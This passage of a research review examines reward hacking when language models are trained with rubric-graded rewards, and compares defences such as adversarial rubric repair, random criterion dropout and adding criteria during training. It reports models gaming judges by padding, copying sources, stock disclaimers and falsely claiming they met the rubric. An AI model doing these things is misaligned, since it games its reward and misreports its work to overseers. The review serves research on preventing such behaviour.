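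In their instructions, Zhang and colleagues warn against rubrics in which every criterion has the form "the response mentions A". Yet the criterion that broke the tie between the two diagnoses was whether the answer "mentions" an urgent scan. Both answers were strong and came from a model that had never trained on the rubric, but a model trained on such rubrics may learn to mention scans whether or not the patient needs one.

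A judge giving an overall rating can deduct points for a fault that nobody foresaw. That is why Mahmoud and colleagues' reference judges, who worked without the rubric, preferred the untrained model's medical answers. However, no model had trained on those judges' ratings. A measure nearly always looks more trustworthy before a model has had the chance to exploit it, and a model trained on the overall ratings might have found different weaknesses. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* trained a model on overall ratings, and it did worse on AlpacaEval than before training. To compare the rewards fairly, researchers would have to train a separate model on each reward and grade every model with all the rewards.

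### Does a shortcut work on other questions?

Item-specific criteria should make some shortcuts earn less reward. Suppose a training set has 10,000 questions. If the line "all of this information is accurate" fools the judge on a generic accuracy criterion, it earns points on all 10,000. A phrase that fools the judge only on the criterion "states the bleeding risk" earns points on one question, so the model would gain little by using it elsewhere.

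Generic rewards do show the first pattern. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training with a judge that compared each answer with a fixed one on the same nine attributes for every prompt. With the first version of the recipe, the model's results on new prompts peaked early and then collapsed as it exploited the judge. The developers also had to penalize length because the judge preferred longer answers. With the final version, results kept improving throughout training, so a generic rubric doesn't always lead to collapse.

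In another example, *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studied systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the documents support, which amounts to one generic criterion. The judge had the documents but no reference answer. A sentence copied from a document is always supported by it, so models learned to copy instead of writing their own answers. Penalties for copying only led them to other shortcuts.

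A specific criterion would have blocked part of this. A system with a leaflet about ibuprofen can copy the sentence about children's doses and count as faithful to its source, but that sentence earns nothing for "states the bleeding risk". Copying the sentence about bleeding would still earn credit, so the criterion forces the system to find the relevant fact but not to explain what it means for this user.

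*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on which errors spread. Yue and Vance trained models on questions with short factual answers, using judges with different blind spots. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question only. But one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model trained with it refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. When Yue and Vance changed just those 12 verdicts by hand, refusals rose from 5% to 90%, and overall accuracy didn't reveal the problem.

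These experiments didn't use rubrics, but they suggest which errors in rubric grading are dangerous. If one rubric credits aspirin as a safe alternative, the model may repeat that mistake mainly on the same question. If the judge accepts half of any two-part criterion, the error can affect every question that has such a criterion. All three judge errors that Mahmoud and colleagues identified affect a whole class of criteria in this way. Writing new criteria for each question doesn't remove them, because the same judge applies all the rubrics.

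Item-specific rubrics also overlap. If 3,000 of the 10,000 rubrics give points for advising the user to see a doctor, one stock sentence earns points on all 3,000, just as it would under a generic criterion. This is probably why safety disclaimers became more common in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run.

Some shortcuts don't depend on the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that during rubric training, a model increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could still give these answers high scores. A model can make such a claim about any question, so item-specific criteria offer no protection. They also didn't protect against the biases Wang and colleagues planted, which spread through HealthBench training even though the criteria came from each conversation's own rubric.

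Specific rubrics therefore seem to limit shortcuts that depend on the content of one criterion, but not those that depend on the judge. They also create an incentive to list the facts they name, because an answer can earn points for these facts without discussing them, as the edits in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed. A generic criterion such as "explains the reasons for its advice" doesn't reward a bare list in the same way, if the judge applies it properly.

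No experiment has measured these effects separately. Gunjal and colleagues compared specific rubrics with a generic one, but also changed the number and weights of the criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues added a generic criterion to every checklist, and all of Zhang and colleagues' rubrics were specific. Mang and colleagues compared their rubric judge with a model given a fixed list of common faults, and the rubric judge was better at spotting unsound solutions (an F1 of 0.69 against 0.55). However, only the rubric judge had learned from Gemini's scores, and the researchers didn't use the fixed list to train a model.

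A cleaner test would be to train two models on the same questions with the same judge, using specific criteria for one and generic criteria for the other. Both rubrics would need the same number of criteria and the same balance between criteria that check whether something is present and criteria that check whether it is absent. People would then rate the models' answers without a rubric. The model trained on generic criteria should get worse sooner if the bigger problem is shortcuts that work on any question, while the model trained on specific criteria should get worse sooner if the bigger problem is answers that merely mention what a criterion asks for.

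## Which changes make a rubric harder to exploit?

Developers can repair a rubric before training, change how they calculate scores from it, or revise it as the model learns. Using a stronger judge or stopping training when the self-internalization gap peaks can also help, but neither fixes a faulty rubric. No study has compared the remedies below, and each was tested differently, so their gains aren't directly comparable.

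### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have a language model deliberately write bad answers that get full marks, as the aspirin answer did, then use them to repair the rubric before any training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

1. An attacker model sees the question and the rubric. It writes an answer that should meet every criterion but still fail the task, and describes the flaw.
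2. The judge grades the answer. The attack succeeds only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this flaw and similar ones.
5. The change stands only if the answer now loses marks and a reviewer model finds that it hasn't damaged the other valid criteria.

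The process stops after seven rounds, or after three rounds in a row without an accepted change. For the ibuprofen rubric, a repair might replace "names an alternative painkiller" with "names a painkiller that is safe with a blood thinner".

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics in a single attempt, the judge scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, and this rose to 77.1% after the repairs. Rubrics refined by comparing good answers, the method Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Chasing the Tail*, reached 74.0%. The repairs hardly lengthened the rubrics (from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on average in one benchmark), so they mostly made the criteria more exact.

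Writing out the flawed answers seems to matter. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate flaw. But both versions also skipped the quality judge's check, which may explain part of the difference.

The gain also depended on the model. On the JudgeBench benchmark, repairs raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.2 with GPT-4.1 and 0.9 with GLM-5.1, whose first-draft rubrics already reached 85.4% accuracy. The same model attacked, checked and repaired each rubric, so a mistake it can't detect will probably survive.

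The researchers then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 real user requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other automatically written rubrics. With Qwen2.5-7B, the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics did slightly better on AlpacaEval's ordinary win rate (40.0% against 39.6%), but the repaired ones did better after a correction for length (33.6% against 31.9%). This suggests that the repaired rubrics reward padding less. These results are only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers did not compare the training judge's scores with a reference judge's as training went on.

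RubricArmor needs several model calls per round for every question. But a developer has to run it only once, and it stopped early for more than half of the questions.

### What do the repairs cost in reliability?

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) measured how rubric repairs affect agreement between judges. It used generic rubrics built from pairs of answers that people had compared. For each criterion, an attacker model wrote 500 answers meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. An attack succeeded if the judge gave the answer at least 7 out of 10 and another model, which wasn't shown the score, confirmed the violation.

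| Rubric | Successful attacks | Agreement between judges (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 46.4% | 0.531 |
| Repaired, with a limit on lost agreement | 36.0% | 0.519 |
| Repaired, without a limit | 29.9% | 0.488 |

The repairs included stating when a criterion applies, listing things the judge must not reward, and capping the score of an answer that lacks something essential. The first 10 percentage points of protection lowered agreement very little. The next 6 lowered it by more than twice as much, perhaps because judges can interpret each added condition differently.

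Repairing the rubrics did not make judges better at predicting which answer people preferred, and their accuracy stayed at about 65%. Dropping criteria that didn't favour the preferred answers raised accuracy to 68.6%, but 43.2% of attacks on the resulting rubric still succeeded. Dropping criteria this way did much less to stop attacks than rewriting them did.

High agreement between judges doesn't show that a rubric is hard to exploit. Roy and colleagues also tested rubrics from other methods, including two that averaged three or four broad criteria. Judges agreed about equally on both (alphas of 0.56 and 0.58), but attacks succeeded 52% of the time on one and 33% on the other. The easiest rubric to exploit was one of these broad ones, though Roy and colleagues may be right in suggesting that their own more specific criteria gave the attacker a precise target.

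These rates are approximate, because people who checked the answers that the other model had called violations agreed about 73% of the time. The study also didn't train a model on any of the rubrics, so it shows how often a deliberate attack works, which may differ from how often a model would learn to exploit the rubric during training.

### Leaving out criteria at random

Rubric Dropout varies which criteria count from step to step without changing the criteria themselves, so a trick no longer earns the same points at every step. Yang and colleagues proposed it to counter the decline they had seen in the reference judge's score while the training judge's score kept rising.

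With dropout, the algorithm leaves out a new random subset of each question's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. Within a step, it scores all 16 answers to a question on the same criteria.

The answers have to be scored on the same selection of criteria because GRPO compares their scores. Suppose two identical answers to the ibuprofen question state the bleeding risk but give no daily limit. If the algorithm scored one only on the bleeding risk and the other only on the daily limit, the first would get full marks and the second nothing. GRPO would then reinforce the first and discourage the second.

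Dropout doesn't change which answers come out ahead on average. An answer's lead over its group is the sum of its leads on each criterion. If the algorithm drops each criterion independently with probability f, the average lead shrinks to 1 − f of its original size, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this shrinkage. What dropout adds is noise:

**variance of an answer's lead = f × (1 − f) × sum of (lead on each criterion)²**

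Suppose two answers are each 5 points ahead of their group. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, and the second is 1 point ahead on each of five. If f is 0.5, both keep a lead of 2.5 points on average, but the first keeps its lead only half the time, while the second keeps at least part of its lead 97% of the time. Training should therefore move more steadily towards broad improvements than towards a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it causes the benefit. The same reasoning may also explain why dropout can't eliminate hacking, since the trick still raises an answer's score on average.

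Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. The reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs about 20 times as much and only checked the results. It graded answers to difficult HealthBench questions and to the research questions in ResearchQA, always using every criterion. The table shows the average percentage score it gave late in training (steps 400 to 600).

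| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

With about half the criteria dropped, the largest model's score late in training was about 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science. Its scores still declined, but more slowly. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The difference lasted when training ran for two full passes through the questions.

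The peaks were similar, at 31.2% and 31.5% in medicine, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't afford regular checks by a reference judge and may train for too long.

The smaller gains may be partly due to chance, because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues repeated one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped. Its late score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so only one run showed the 3-point gain reported in the table. The 2-point gain for the largest medical model could also be due to chance, but the 7-point gain in science is less likely to be.

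With dropout, the largest medical model improved most on criteria about context, such as whether a reply considers the user's situation. At step 600, it met 31% of these criteria without dropout and 44% with half the criteria dropped. Its results on communication barely changed. In science, the model trained without dropout produced mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists late in training, and all of these late answers reached the length limit.

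Dropout needs no extra judge calls, because the training judge grades the whole list at once and the algorithm then discards some of the verdicts. It also hardly lowered the model's score on the full training rubric, which went from 98.0% to 97.6% in medicine. Dropping too many criteria seems to hurt, though. With about 60% of them gone, the medical score late in training was slightly lower than without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the question.

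Randomly removing half the criteria at each step also risks weakening the essential ones. For example, the penalty for recommending ibuprofen without a warning would apply at only about half the steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers could exempt criteria that must always count, but they haven't tested this.

### Why near-duplicates have to disappear together

Dropping one criterion does little if another rewards the same thing. Suppose a rubric states a requirement r times and the algorithm drops each criterion independently with probability f. The algorithm removes the requirement only if it drops all r copies, which has probability fʳ. When f is 0.5, this probability is 50% for one copy, 25% for two and 12.5% for three.

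Real rubrics can include the same requirement twice. One RubricHub rubric covers a partial elbow dislocation that is common in small children. One of its criteria requires the age range in which the injury is most frequent, and another requires the same range as exact numbers in a separate sentence. An answer that states this range will usually earn points for it even when one of the two criteria is missing from the rubric.

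Yang and colleagues' solution, Block Dropout, groups criteria with similar wording before training and keeps or drops each group as a whole. A repeated requirement then disappears with probability f, as if the rubric had stated it only once. Block Dropout raised the largest model's late score by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science compared with dropping criteria independently.

Block Dropout also raised the smaller models' scores by up to 2.8 points. But the largest gain came from the medical setting the researchers ran twice, and in the other pair of runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower. The argument for dropping duplicates together is sound, but the size of the benefit is still uncertain.

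### Adding criteria as the model changes

Dropout can't penalise a fault that the rubric never mentions. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding criteria during training. In its example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say this, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is meant to be useful, and the other adds an unnecessary detail about solubility in acid. The rubric scores them equally, but comparing them reveals a merit and a fault that the rubric missed.

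At each training step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version, or from the model before training. It turns the differences into new criteria and merges duplicates. This adds about eight criteria to the question's original rubric.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expand the rubric. They assume that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric lacks. They then show that the error in the direction of training has an upper limit:

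**error in the direction of training ≤ a factor that depends on the model × total weight of the missing criteria**

Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit, but this argument only holds if the criterion is part of true quality. If o3-mini adds one that isn't, it adds a new source of error to training.

They tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general questions with human-written rubrics. The first column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers on AlpacaEval, and the second shows that rate adjusted for answer length.

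| Criteria used in training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written, plus fixed generic criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Human-written, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Human-written, plus criteria drawn from comparisons | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The new criteria raised the win rate by 8.6 percentage points, but by only 2.4 after adjusting for answer length, so much of the gain seems tied to longer answers. Fixed generic criteria did about as well after the adjustment, though the version that compared answers with those of the untrained model reached 31.5%. The method also slightly improved scores on other tests, for example from 36.2% to 38.1% on a difficult science test with no rubric.

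Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach in *DR Tulu* to train an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long reports. The rubric for each question starts with criteria based on a web search, which stay in place throughout. During training, GPT-4.1 reads the model's answers and the searches behind them, then writes new criteria that reward useful information the rubric lacks. It also writes negative criteria to penalise tricks that have appeared, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate.

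To keep the rubric short, the system discards new criteria that give every answer the same score, since GRPO can't use them to distinguish between answers. It then keeps the remaining criteria whose scores vary most.

With the new criteria, the model's average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points higher than without them, and the gap widened as training went on. The new criteria also brought in facts the model had found, so the result doesn't show how much of this modest gain came from blocking tricks. Shao and colleagues also found that higher training scores didn't always mean higher benchmark scores.

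Favouring the criteria on which answers differ most may also be risky. Yang and colleagues tested a related method that gives those criteria more weight. Its late medical score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the run without a defence. They suggest that answers may differ on a criterion because some have started to exploit it. DR Tulu can counter this by adding a penalty for the new trick, but nobody has tested its selection rule separately.

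Adding criteria takes more computation than dropping them, because a model has to compare answers and write criteria throughout training. That model may not need to be strong, though. DR Tulu's average score was 53.9 before this stage of training. After 1,000 steps, it was 59.6 when OpenAI's models wrote the criteria and did the judging, and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, did both.

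### Penalising known tricks

Developers who already know a trick can add a criterion against it to every rubric. In early experiments at Meta, He, Li and colleagues (*AdvancedIF*, 2025) found that models' answers were misleading the judge with claims such as "all instructions are followed". The researchers added two criteria to every question's rubric, one requiring a clean answer without long self-evaluation and the other requiring that the last sentence not be cut off. Generic criteria like these suit a trick that works on any question.

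Failing either one reduced the reward to 0, because an answer earned a reward of 1 only if it met every criterion. An answer full of self-praise could therefore lose the whole reward, whereas it would lose only 5% under a rubric that adds up 20 equal criteria.

He et al. report that the tricks came back when they removed the two criteria, but they give examples rather than rates. They had also trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its F1 agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728. The training probably matters, because a judge that accepts an answer's claim to be perfect might also accept that the answer is clean.

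The all-or-nothing reward also did better than a partial reward for the share of criteria met, averaging 58.1% on the AdvancedIF benchmark against 53.6%. But the benchmark counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, which favours a model trained that way. On instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, the partial reward did better, at 64.4% against 56.4%.

All-or-nothing scoring makes a reward less reliable when the judge makes mistakes. If a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a perfect answer to a question with ten criteria gets the reward only about 60% of the time. If a question is so hard that every answer in a group fails at least one criterion, they all get 0 and give GRPO no training signal. It might be safer to cap the score only for the few faults that are never acceptable.

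Penalties can also introduce new mistakes. Li et al.'s model did worse on HealthBench when its training included penalties, which they attributed to the judge's errors on negative criteria. He et al. avoided one likely source of confusion by wording their criteria so that "yes" always meant the answer was good. Their approach still covers only tricks someone has already noticed, while the comparisons in Online Rubrics Elicitation and DR Tulu can reveal new ones.

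### Keeping scores comparable

A changing rubric doesn't disrupt GRPO, which compares only answers to the same question at the same step. But it makes the training score a poor record of progress, because scores from different versions aren't comparable. Dropout avoids this problem because the judge still grades every criterion, so the developer can record the full-rubric score alongside the training score.

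Shan and Shao warn that criteria which change along with the model can create feedback loops. Suppose the model that writes the criteria is biased toward long lists of precautions. It adds a criterion that rewards them, the trained model writes more of them, and the next comparison produces another criterion about precautions. Each new rubric would then fit the model's answers better without describing users' needs any better. A fixed rubric can't drift in this way, but it gives the trained model more time to exploit a shortcut.

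The sensible solution is to let the training rubric change but evaluate on a separate, fixed set of questions and rubrics. Rezaei and colleagues did this, testing their models on human-written rubrics that contained none of the new criteria. Including those criteria would have meant grading the model partly on points drawn from its own answers. Yang and colleagues also used separate test questions and criteria, and a different judge.

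Separate rubrics can still have the same blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model improved on HealthBench's rubrics, yet judges who worked without a rubric mostly preferred the untrained model's answers to other medical questions. The main tests of Rubric Dropout and DR Tulu also relied on rubrics, so they could have missed a similar decline. The studies of RubricArmor and Online Rubrics Elicitation included direct comparisons of whole answers, which can catch faults that no criterion covers. The length-adjusted results show why developers need to check whether a preferred answer is better or just longer.
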